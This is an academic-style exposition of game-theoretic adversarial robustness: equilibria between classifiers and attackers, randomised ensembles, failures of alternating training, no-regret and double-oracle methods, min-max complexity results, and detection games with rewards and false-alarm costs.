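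Their motivating example has inputs on a line. Half the data is negative and sits at 0. A quarter is positive and sits at −1, and the last quarter is positive and sits at 1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. Classifier f₁ labels everything below −½ positive, and f₂ labels everything above ½ positive. The attacker always moves the positive points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, so its only real decision is where to send the negative points. The error rates are:

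| | Negatives move to −1 | Negatives move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | 100% | 50% |
| **f₂** | 50% | 100% |

An attacker can raise the error rate to 100% against either classifier alone. Choosing between the two with a fair coin limits the error rate to 75%, and an attacker who also tosses a coin can keep it at 75%, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

But this is the equilibrium only when the defender has no other classifiers. A constant classifier that labels everything negative is wrong on half the data whatever the attacker does, which is a lower error rate than the mixture's. An attacker who moves every point to 0 forces an error rate of at least 50%, because no classifier can then tell the points apart. If the constant classifier is allowed, the game therefore has a pure equilibrium with a value of 50%, and randomising doesn't help.

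Meunier and colleagues' general theorem states that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P})}\mathbb{E}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big]\;=\;\max_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(\mathbb{P})}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

where μ is the defender's mixture over parameter settings θ, and the average is over θ drawn from μ and (x, y) drawn from ℚ. The loss l must be bounded, non-negative and upper semicontinuous in the input. The error count qualifies if the classifier's output varies continuously and an input exactly on the boundary counts as an error.

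The theorem gives approximate equilibria. For any positive tolerance, some mixture comes within that tolerance of the value. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has a finite list of classifiers, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss never jumps up at a limit as the parameters change. The error count can violate this last condition, as it did in the threshold example at exactly 1.

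The theorem also requires a defender who can randomise. Meunier and colleagues prove a version for single classifiers when the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex. They think this result has limited use because earlier work proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count under attack.

### Computing a mixture

For a finite list of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with equal weights. In each round it finds a strong attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under that attack, and moves weight away from the classifiers with high losses. With L classifiers and T rounds, the best mixture it finds has a worst-case error rate within

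$$2\delta + 2\sqrt{L/T}$$

of the optimum on the training data, where δ is the inaccuracy of the attack search. With four classifiers and 10,000 rounds, the second term is four percentage points. The first term may be the larger one, because finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even when the classifiers are linear. No efficient method is known for problems of that kind.

The neural network experiments used a heuristic version that also trains the classifiers. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks were more robust than a single adversarially trained network by a little more than 1%. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. Each result was the better of two runs. These results are weak evidence that mixing helps in practice, but they are not evidence against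 the theorem.

### An equilibrium around a fixed classifier

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, keep the classifier fixed and let both players shift its inputs. The attacker chooses a shift for each input. The defender doesn't know the original input, so it must use one shift for all of them, which it may choose at random. Each shift has length at most ε.

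They assume that the boundary is flat near every data point. The attacker's best shift is then always to move the point straight towards the boundary, as far as the budget allows. This is the fast gradient method, the equivalent of FGSM when the budget limits total distance instead of the change to each pixel. This attack remains the best whatever shift the defender adds, so the defender only has to find the defensive shift that protects the most points.

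For example, suppose every point lies at distance 1 from a straight boundary, with 60% on the left and 40% on the right, and both players can shift points by up to 2. Without a defence, the attacker pushes every point across the boundary. If the defender shifts every point 1.5 to the left, the points on the left stay correctly classified, but those on the right are misclassified. No defence does better, so robust accuracy at equilibrium is 60%.

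Pal and Vidal prove that the fast gradient method and a form of randomised smoothing, which adds a random shift to the input, are in equilibrium. Their smoothing draws at random from the shifts that protect the most points, whereas the usual kind adds noise equally in all directions. They also point out that always using one of these best shifts works equally well, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on randomisation.

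Pal and Vidal's equilibrium result depends heavily on the assumption that the boundary is flat near the data, with no data point within 2ε of a bend. They call this reasonable for networks with piecewise-linear boundaries because the bends take up no volume in the input space. But the region within 2ε of a bend does have volume, and a large network can have many bends.

If boundaries were flat at this scale, one gradient step would be about as good as many. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network withstood a single-step attack but not PGD, so the flatness assumption can fail badly. But Pal and Vidal found the single-step attack stronger than PGD in their experiments on pairs of classes from two simple image datasets. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 53.3% under the single-step attack and 71.9% under PGD, and their defence raised these to 71.2% and 94.0%. They call these figures approximate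 accuracies, and their game checks labels on a linear approximation of the classifier, so the test stays close to the theory's assumptions.

### Randomised ensembles under a better attack

The 13-point gain reported for BAT did not hold up. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that adapted PGD, the attack used to measure the gain, can miss adversarial examples that are easy to find. Adapted PGD follows the gradient of the average loss over the classifiers in the mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, this is the same as attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the mixture.

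Suppose a defender tosses a fair coin to choose between two linear classifiers, and an attacker can move an input a distance of at most 1. Moving the input 0.9 to the right fools the first classifier, and moving it 0.9 upwards fools the second. The average gradient points diagonally, so PGD moves the input about 0.71 in each direction and fools neither. The mixture appears perfectly robust on this input, although moving the input 0.9 to the right would fool it half the time.

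The alternative attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. It looks for a change to the perturbation that fools the current classifier, and keeps the change if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. For mixtures of linear classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists within the budget.

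Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT mixtures with five network designs on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the mixtures' robust accuracy was 9 to 15 points higher than that of a single adversarially trained network under adapted PGD, but 3 to 6 points lower under ARC. For ResNet-20, the mixture's robust accuracy was 61.1% under adapted PGD and 40.7% under ARC, versus 45.7% for the single network. The best weighting under ARC always used only the first network.

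With ten random restarts, PGD made the ResNet-20 mixture look slightly more robust, at 62.95%. The restarts found perturbations with a higher average loss, but these caused fewer errors. Robey and colleagues' objection to surrogate losses applies here too. Meunier and colleagues also attacked the average loss in their experiments, so their gain of about 1% may be an overestimate as well.

This removes the main experimental support for using such mixtures, but it doesn't refute the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which assumes exact best responses and an attacker who is penalized for perturbing inputs.

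### When one classifier does as well

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) ask when randomised ensembles are useful in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that the answer depends on which single classifiers the defender could use instead. A mixture can beat every classifier in a given set, but with two classes, some deterministic classifier, possibly outside that set, always does at least as well as the mixture.

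Suppose a randomised classifier calls an input x positive with probability p(x). Each cutoff between 0 and 1 gives a fixed rule that calls x positive whenever p(x) is above the cutoff. For a negative input, the attacker's best chance of fooling the randomised classifier is the highest p it can reach. If that is 0.3, the attacker can fool the fixed rule for 30% of the possible cutoffs. Positive inputs work the same way. The randomised classifier's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the fixed rules' error rates over all cutoffs, so at least one fixed rule does no worse than the randomised classifier.

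In Meunier and colleagues' example, tossing a coin between f₁ and f₂ gives a probability p of predicting positive that is 0 near the centre and ½ farther out. Under attack, the rule from any cutoff below ½ makes 100% errors, while any higher cutoff gives the constant negative classifier, which makes 50% errors. Averaged over cutoffs from 0 to 1, the error rate is 75%, the same as the mixture's.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the set of classifiers that contains such a replacement for randomised ensembles and for methods that add noise to the input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to make noise-adding classifiers deterministic while keeping their performance. The replacement can require more computation, though, because the defender has to run every network in an ensemble to compute p(x), while a randomised ensemble runs only one per input.

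With three or more classes, randomising can help even when the defender may use any classifier. Suppose a dataset has one cat, one dog and one fox, and an attacker can turn any two, but not all three, into the same picture. There are three ambiguous pictures: cat–dog, dog–fox and fox–cat. An animal is safe only if the classifier gives that animal's label to both ambiguous pictures it can become. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one animal, so its robust accuracy is at most one third.

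Suppose there are two classifiers. The first labels the three pictures cat, dog and fox, and the second labels them dog, fox and cat. Each alone has a robust accuracy of zero, because the attacker can turn every animal into a picture that the classifier mislabels. But the attacker must choose one picture per animal, and each picture fools only one of the two classifiers. Choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin therefore gives a robust accuracy of one half. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study discrete data like this, and concludes that randomisation can play a crucial role when there are more than two classes.

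### Hidden and observed draws

The coin in that example works only if the attacker can't see how it landed. An attacker who knows which classifier is running picks the picture that fools it, and robust accuracy drops from one half to zero. In symbols, the error rates are

$$\text{hidden draw:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,l(\theta,(x',y))\Big]$$

$$\text{observed draw:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{x'}\;l(\theta,(x',y))\Big]$$

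where x′ ranges over the inputs that the attacker can reach from x. In the first formula the attacker picks one x′ for the whole mixture. In the second it picks a different x′ for each θ. The second error rate is the average of the single classifiers' error rates under attack, so it can never be lower than that of the best one.

Pinot and colleagues, Meunier and colleagues, and Dbouk and Shanbhag all assume a hidden draw. Their attackers know the probabilities but not the outcome.

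In the detector table, if attackers can see which detector was drawn, the equilibrium mixture's detection rate falls from 66% to 50%, below the 60% that D2 guarantees alone. In general, if a company runs D1 with probability p and lets attackers see the draw, its detection rate is 60 − 50p per cent, so any use of D1 lowers the rate.

Attackers may also learn the draw for only a share s of the files. The equilibrium mixture then catches (66 − 16s)%, which is more than the 60% that D2 catches alone only if s is below 3/8. Above that point, no other mixture beats D2, so the company should run D2 on every file.

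## Why alternating training can fail to reach equilibrium

Players who take turns may never reach an equilibrium, even in a game that has one. In the detector table, the best response to D1 is A2, which brings the detection rate to 10%. The best response to A2 is D2, which brings it to 80%, and the best response to D2 is A1, which brings it to 60%. The best response to A1 is D1, which brings the rate to 90% and restarts the cycle.

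None of these readings equals the game's value of 66%, and neither does their average of 60%. The company will report 80% or 90% if it measures just after switching detectors, and 10% or 60% if it waits for the attacker to respond. Averaging the strategies doesn't give the equilibrium either, because over a full cycle the company runs each detector half the time, and that mixture guarantees only 45%.

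*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) attributes such cycles to the players' opposed goals. If both players wanted to lower the same number, every switch would lower it, so play could never return to an earlier position. When one player lowers the number and the other raises it, play can return to an earlier position and repeat.

### A linear classifier that keeps changing its mind

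Balcan and colleagues found the same behaviour in a game between a classifier and an attacker. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of a weighted sum of features, wᵀx. Feature i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and the features are independent once the label is fixed. The defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{T}(x+\delta))\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

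The first term is the hinge loss, which is positive when an input is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second term penalises large weights. The attacker can shift each feature by at most ε. The strongest attack shifts every feature by the full ε against the sign of that feature's weight. This shift is the same for all inputs in a class, so it moves the whole class towards the boundary.

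Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, which means that the attacker can push its mean to zero or past it. They prove that the weight on such a feature cannot keep its sign from one round to the next:

1. Suppose the weight is positive. The attacker lowers the feature by ε in the positive class and raises it by ε in the negative class, so the positive-class mean becomes μᵢ − ε, which is zero or negative.
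2. The defender retrains on the altered data, where the feature no longer points to the positive class. If it gave the feature a positive weight, it could reduce that weight to zero without raising the expected hinge loss, and the penalty would fall.
3. The new weight is therefore zero or negative. By the mirror-image argument, a negative weight becomes zero or positive.

Suppose a single feature has mean 0.3 and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. While the weight is positive, the attacker shifts the positive-class mean to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The defender then learns a negative weight, so the attacker reverses direction and shifts the mean to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The defender learns a positive weight again, and the attacker shifts the mean back to −0.2. If the model has only this feature, the best weight is never exactly zero, so the cycle continues forever.

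With more features, the weight on a non-robust feature could settle at zero, so the sign rule alone doesn't prove that training fails to converge. Balcan and colleagues prove that it fails to converge for data with one feature that matches the label with probability p and many others only weakly related to the label. Their theorem requires bounded variances, enough weak features, a strong enough penalty on the weights, and an attack budget more than twice the mean of each weak feature. The last condition ensures that an attacked mean is always farther from zero than the original, so the defender still gains by using the weak features. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because its attacked mean of −0.2 is closer to zero than its original mean of 0.3.

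### The equilibrium that training misses

This game does have a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the feature by 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the feature's mean is 0 in both classes. The defender's best weight for the feature is then zero. At zero weight, every shift of the feature gives the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to change. The full shift of 0.5 does more damage to a fixed model that uses the feature, but it also makes the feature informative again with the opposite sign. Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in their game, that all equilibria have the same classifier, and that this classifier ignores all non-robust features.

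Pinot and colleagues ruled out pure equilibria, but their game penalizes the attacker for changes that achieve nothing. The equilibrium here depends on such a change. The attacker shifts a feature that the model doesn't use, which has no effect on the current loss but keeps the feature useless to the defender. With a penalty, the attacker would stop shifting it. The feature would then be informative again, the defender would start using it, and the attacker would have a reason to attack it.

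For a linear model, the defender can avoid taking turns altogether. Balcan and colleagues substitute the formula for the strongest attack into the loss, which gives

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{T}x + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is an ordinary minimisation, and its solution gives non-robust features zero weight. Any weight on a feature now carries a cost of ε per unit, which is at least as much as the feature's mean can earn back.

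In an experiment on synthetic data with one feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features, alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% robust accuracy. Direct minimisation scored 70% on both, as expected if the model relies on the robust feature.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with a budget of 64/255 per pixel and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% with alternating training and about 80% with direct minimisation. The weights also kept changing almost three times as much from round to round in alternating training. At a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% with direct minimisation and 0% with alternating training.

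What this implies about deep networks depends heavily on the number of gradient steps. When the defender took only one step per round, the two procedures were about equally robust. One additional step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and two additional steps lowered it by almost 20. The theorem describes a defender who retrains completely against each attack. Mądry and colleagues make one small update before computing a new attack, so their procedure is closer to the one-step case, where the experiment showed little harm.

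*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects that earlier game-theoretic work, including that of Balcan and colleagues, covers only toy models, not the training of practical deep networks. The objection is fair, although the paper explains robust overfitting in a similar way, attributing the late fall in robust accuracy to non-robust features that the network memorises after the learning rate drops.

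### Responding to the whole history

The simplest repair is for each player to remember more than the opponent's last move. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each round has two steps:

1. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each option so far.
2. Each player chooses the best response to that mixture, and both choices join the history.

Robinson proved in the same year that the players' historical frequencies approach equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

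In the detector table, suppose play starts with D1 and A2, and an indifferent player repeats its last choice. The company switches to D2 in the second round, and the attacker keeps using A2 until D1's share of past rounds falls below 20%. The attacker then uses A1 for many rounds, until A1's share exceeds 70% and the company returns to D1. After 87 rounds, the company has used D1 nine times (10%), a mixture that guarantees 63.1% detection. The attacker has used A1 61 times (70%), a mixture that holds detection to at most 66.1%.

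The difference between these two figures is the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero exactly at equilibrium, so it can also be used to check a reported value. Here the gap doesn't fall steadily. It was 5.7 points after 21 rounds, 7.9 after 29, and 3.0 after 87.

### Learning with low regret

No-regret methods give a definite rate of progress. A player's regret is how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had always played the best single option in hindsight. In the four-step cycle, the company caught 60% of attacks on average, but always running D2 against the same attacks would have caught 70%, so its regret is 10 points. The attacker could have held detection to 45% by always using A2, so its regret is 15 points. A method is no-regret if its average regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever the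 opponent does.

Multiplicative weights is a standard example:

1. Give every option the same weight.
2. Play each option with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. See how well every option would have done against the opponent's mixture in that round.
4. Multiply each option's weight by a factor that is larger the better it did, and return to step 2.

A bad round therefore lowers an option's probability without eliminating it. This avoids the abrupt switches that caused the cycle.

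Low regret for both players implies a strategy pair close to equilibrium. Write r(p, q) for the detection rate when the company plays mixture p and the attacker plays q. Let p̄ and q̄ be the players' mixtures averaged over all rounds, and r̄ the average detection rate. Adding the two regrets gives

$$\Big(\max_{D} r(D,\bar q) - \bar r\Big) + \Big(\bar r - \min_{A} r(\bar p, A)\Big) \;=\; \max_{D} r(D,\bar q) - \min_{A} r(\bar p, A)$$

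The average rate r̄ cancels, and the right-hand side is the duality gap of the averaged strategies. The gap is therefore at most the sum of the average regrets, and in a table like this one it equals that sum. For the four-step cycle, the gap is 10 + 15 = 25 points.

With n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights with a suitable step size has an average regret of at most √(ln n / 2T) after T rounds. If both players use it, the duality gap is at most √(2 ln n / T). With 100 strategies a side, a gap of 0.02 (two percentage points) takes 2 × ln 100 / 0.02², or about 23,000 rounds. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The number of strategies has less effect, since two a side would still need about 3,500 rounds. These are worst-case figures, and an easy game may need far fewer rounds.

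The algorithm of Meunier and colleagues for a finite list of classifiers updates the defender's weights in a similar way.

### Adding options one at a time

Both fictitious play and multiplicative weights assume that someone can evaluate every option in each round. The double oracle method avoids this by starting with a restricted game, which contains only a few options for each side:

1. Solve the restricted game exactly, for example as a linear program.
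2. Search all the available options for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
3. If neither response improves on the restricted equilibrium, stop, because that equilibrium also holds in the full game.
4. Otherwise add the new options and return to step 1.

Suppose the company starts with only D1 and the attacker with only A1, so the restricted game has a value of 90%. The attacker's search finds A2, which lowers detection to 10%. The attacker now plays A2, and the company's search finds D2, which raises detection to 80%. The third restricted game is the full table, which has a value of 66%, and neither search finds an improvement.

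The searches also give lower and upper bounds on the true value. In the first round, D1 guarantees at least 10% detection and an attacker who uses only A1 can keep detection to at most 90%, so the value lies between 10% and 90%. In the second round, it lies between 10% and 80%. If both players have finitely many options, the method must eventually stop, though in the worst case it adds all of them first.

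For neural networks, finding a best response means training a new network or running a new attack search against the opponent's current mixture. Population methods do this repeatedly and keep the earlier networks, so each new opponent must do well against old strategies as well as recent ones. Pinot and colleagues' boosted adversarial training resembles one round of this for the defender, since it adds a second classifier trained on attacks against the first.

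The guarantee depends on the search finding any attack that would lower the detection rate. If the search missed a third attack that both detectors catch 30% of the time, for example, the method would stop at 66%, although the value of the full game is 30%.

### The average strategy and the final network

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights guarantee average convergence, meaning that the strategies averaged over many rounds approach equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence is stronger and requires the strategies in the final round to approach equilibrium themselves.

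In the detector table, the company does better by using D1 more whenever the attacker uses A1 more than 70% of the time. Once the company uses D1 more than 20% of the time, the attacker shifts towards A2. The company then shifts back towards D2, and the attacker returns to A1. With multiplicative weights, the players can circle the equilibrium without settling there, even though their averages approach it. Balcan and colleagues cite Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, who showed this cycling in 2018 for a family of no-regret methods that includes multiplicative weights. Other methods do have last-iterate guarantees when the objective is convex-concave (convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's).

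Developers usually deploy the last network or the best checkpoint, not the average strategy, which would be a mixture of checkpoints. To use that mixture, a developer would save a copy of the network after every round and draw one at random for each input, keeping the draw hidden from the attacker. After 23,000 rounds, the developer would have to store 23,000 networks.

A single network with averaged weights differs from a mixture of networks. If the loss is convex in the weights, as in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the averaged model's loss under any given attack is at most the mixture's average loss. This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, whose loss isn't convex in the weights. For example, two networks can make identical predictions with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would combine units with unrelated functions.

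Even a true mixture of checkpoints isn't guaranteed to be near equilibrium. That guarantee requires both players to have low regret, and nobody has shown this for ordinary gradient training of a deep network. The averaged strategies in the four-step cycle were still 25 points from equilibrium because taking turns isn't a no-regret method.

### How hard the general problem is

A better algorithm might find equilibria even when the objective isn't convex-concave, as with deep networks. Complexity theorists have studied whether this is possible for the general problem of minimising a smooth function f(x, y) over x while maximising it over y.

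A global equilibrium may not exist. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example (x − y)², with x and y both between 0 and 1. The minimising player chooses x to match y, and the maximising player chooses y to get away from x, so one of them always wants to move. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that deciding whether even an approximate global equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

In an approximate local equilibrium, neither player can improve by τ or more by moving a distance of at most r. Such an equilibrium always exists if r is below √(2τ/M), where M limits how quickly the gradient can change, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and its hardest members are equivalent to following a path through an exponentially large graph to an endpoint. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete, and no polynomial-time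 method is known for any PPAD-complete problem.

In the proof of this result, one player's choice restricts what the other may do. Adversarial training has no such restriction, because the attacker's perturbation budget doesn't depend on the model's weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the two players face different restrictions of this kind, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in PPAD, even when f is bilinear. Without such restrictions, a bilinear game like the detector table can be solved as a linear program.

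*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removed the condition by proving that finding an approximate local solution is PPAD-hard even if each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. Earlier proofs for other games made one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the imitated player then tries to move away. The new proof combines two hard problems so that any solution to the min-max problem gives a solution to at least one of them.

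PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if PPAD problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, avoid this assumption by considering algorithms that learn about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. They prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even at moderate accuracy and with unlimited computation between queries. For minimisation alone, gradient descent can find an approximate stationary point using a number of queries that grows only with the square of the required accuracy. The min-max problem is also tractable if f is concave in y, but the loss of a deep network generally isn't concave in the perturbation.

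In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even for functions as simple as degree-two polynomials in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. The proof also covers certain zero-sum games between two teams, in which teammates share a payoff but choose separately.

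*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is CLS-hard even when each player controls only a single number between 0 and 1. CLS is a subclass of PPAD, so this is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness. The paper also shows that any deterministic algorithm that uses only values and gradients needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 1/√τ, where τ is now the allowed error. A grid search over two variables can still find a rough solution, so the difficulty is in getting many digits of accuracy.

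These worst-case hardness results rule out an efficient method that works for every function of the stated kind, under their stated assumptions. A particular network and dataset may be much easier, so the results are compatible with the steadily falling loss in Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

Finding a local solution would also not establish robustness. In the game with (x − y)², the point x = y = ½ counts as a solution because both gradients are zero there. But the maximising player's payoff at that point is 0, the lowest possible, and moving y to either end of its range would raise it to ¼. An attack search that stopped at such a point would make the model look safe even though a larger move would have broken it.

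## What an equilibrium detection rate says in security

The detector table can be solved exactly partly because it omits so much. It assumes the attacker cares only about evading detection, although some attacks earn much more than others. It also gives both detectors the same false alarm rate, so the company never has to weigh a missed attack against a false accusation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) includes both considerations in the game. The equilibrium detection rate then depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, and it can fall when the defender's position improves.

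### Rewards, penalties and false alarms

A defender watches the users of a system. Each user is an attacker with probability p and a normal user otherwise, and shows some behaviour v, such as how often they access a valuable server. Normal users don't react to the defender and show behaviour v with a known frequency P_N(v). An attacker chooses v and earns a reward R(v), even if the defender flags them. Flagging an attacker lowers the attacker's payoff by c_d and raises the defender's by the same amount. Flagging a normal user lowers the defender's payoff by c_fa.

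If π(v) is the probability that the defender flags behaviour v, the payoffs are

$$U^{A} = R(v) - c_d\,\pi(v)$$

$$U^{D} = -U^{A} - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\sum_{v'} P_N(v')\,\pi(v')$$

The ratio (1 − p)/p is the number of normal users per attacker, so the defender's payoff is also counted per attacker.

Dritsoula and colleagues give malicious apps as an example that fits the model. The app makes money before the store removes it, and removal costs its owner the income from future ads. Spam doesn't fit, because a spammer earns nothing from an email that the filter blocks. Tax audits don't fit either, because the fine depends on how much the taxpayer hid, and the model requires one fixed c_d. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) gives money launderers a payoff of the same form: the expected value laundered, minus the probability of detection times its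 cost.

### The two indifference conditions

By the indifference principle, an attacker who uses two behaviours v and w at equilibrium gets the same payoff from both, so

$$\pi(w) - \pi(v) = \frac{R(w) - R(v)}{c_d}$$

The defender therefore flags the more profitable attack more often, by just enough to cancel the extra reward.

The second condition applies to any behaviour that the defender flags some of the time but not always. Write α(v) for the share of attackers who use v. Per attacker, flagging v gains the defender α(v)c_d and costs it c_fa for every normal user who does the same thing. The defender is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so

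$$\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\cdot P_N(v)$$

The attacker uses these behaviours in the same proportions as normal users do. If the attacker used one of them, v, more than this, the defender would flag it every time. If the attacker used v less, the defender would stop flagging it, and the attacker would then have a reason to use it more.

In the first formula, how often the defender flags an attack depends on what the attack earns, not on how common the behaviour is among normal users. The second formula, which gives how often attackers choose the attack, uses that normal frequency and leaves out the rewards.

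### Three attacks

Suppose an attacker can choose between behaviours worth 2, 5 and 8. Normal users show these behaviours 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. There are four normal users per attacker. Both c_d and c_fa are 10.

For the attacks worth 5 and 8, the second condition gives frequencies of 4 × (10/10) × 0.1 = 0.4 each. The remaining 0.2 goes to the attack worth 2. The defender would flag that attack's behaviour only if attackers used it with a frequency of at least 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, which is impossible, so the defender never flags it. The attacker can therefore always get 2 safely, and the other two attacks must also yield 2. Solving 5 − 10π = 2 and 8 − 10π = 2 gives detection rates of 0.3 and 0.6.

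| Reward | Normal users | Attackers | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| **5** | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| **8** | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Overall, the defender detects 0.4 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 36% of attacks. Its false alarm rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 9%. The attacker's payoff is 2, and the defender's is −2 − 4 × 10 × 0.09 = −5.6.

No fixed rule does as well. If the defender always flagged the behaviours worth 5 and 8, attackers would settle for 2, but false alarms would lower the defender's payoff to −10. If it always flagged only the behaviour worth 8, attackers would switch to 5 and the defender would get −9. The best fixed rule is never to flag anyone, which gives −8 because every attacker then takes the full reward.

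At equilibrium, the average attack earns 5.6 before penalties, and the defender loses exactly that amount. The gains from catching attackers only offset the losses from false alarms. The defender therefore benefits from its detector through deterrence, since attackers take 5.6 on average instead of 8.

### Why random thresholds are enough

The defender can produce these detection rates by choosing a threshold at random. It flags every behaviour worth 5 or more with probability 0.3, only the behaviour worth 8 with probability 0.3, and nothing otherwise. It therefore flags the behaviour worth 5 with probability 0.3 and the one worth 8 with probability 0.6.

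Dritsoula and colleagues prove that thresholds on the attacker's reward always suffice in their game. The argument has three steps:

1. Both payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through π(v), the chance that it flags each behaviour.
2. At equilibrium, among behaviours that normal users also show, a more rewarding one never has a lower chance of a flag. If it did, attackers would abandon the less rewarding one, and the defender would then stop flagging it.
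3. A mixture of thresholds can produce any set of probabilities that never falls as the reward rises. The defender gives each threshold a weight equal to the increase in π at that reward.

This makes the problem much smaller. With 20 possible behaviours, there are about a million classifiers, since each behaviour can be flagged or not, but only 21 thresholds. The result also matters for choosing features. Logistic regression, a standard method, separates attackers from normal users with a flat boundary, whatever attackers want. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that if the attacker's reward depends on the features in a more complicated way, no setting of the method's weights will be optimal.

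### Why the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one

The two payoffs don't add up to a constant, because false alarms hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker. But the loss from false alarms depends only on the defender's choice of classifier. If we add an amount equal to that loss to the attacker's payoff, the two payoffs sum to zero. The attacker's best response to any given classifier doesn't change, because the added amount is the same for every attack.

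The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and a linear program can find them. Every equilibrium gives the defender the same payoff, although the attacker's payoff can differ. The defender's equilibrium strategy also guarantees that payoff. In the example, the defender gets −5.6 whether the attacker always takes 2, always takes 8, or mixes the three attacks in any way.

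The guarantee covers the payoff, not the detection rate. With the same defence, the detection rate is 0% if attackers always take 2 and 60% if they always take 8. The 66% in the detector table was a guaranteed detection rate only because the payoff in that game was the detection rate.

### What changes the rate

If the penalty c_d doubles to 20, a detection probability of 15% is enough to cancel the extra 3 that an attacker earns by choosing the attack worth 5 over the one worth 2, and 30% is enough for the attack worth 8. The defender also gains more from each correct flag, so fewer attackers need to use a behaviour before the defender flags it every time. Attackers use each of the two riskier attacks 20% of the time instead of 40%. Overall detection falls to 0.2 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 9%.

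The company's payoff has improved from −5.6 to −3.8, because most attackers now choose the least harmful attack. If the company compared only 36% with 9%, it would probably conclude that its detector had become much worse. The table compares this change with three others, each made to the original example.

| Change | Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
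| **None** | 36% | 9% | 2 | −5.6 |
| **c_d rises to 20** | 9% | 4.5% | 2 | −3.8 |
| **c_d falls to 3** | 0% | 0% | 8 | −8.0 |
| **c_fa rises to 20** | 24% | 3% | 5 | −7.4 |
| **Normal users show the behaviours worth 5 and 8 half as often** | 18% | 4.5% | 2 | −3.8 |

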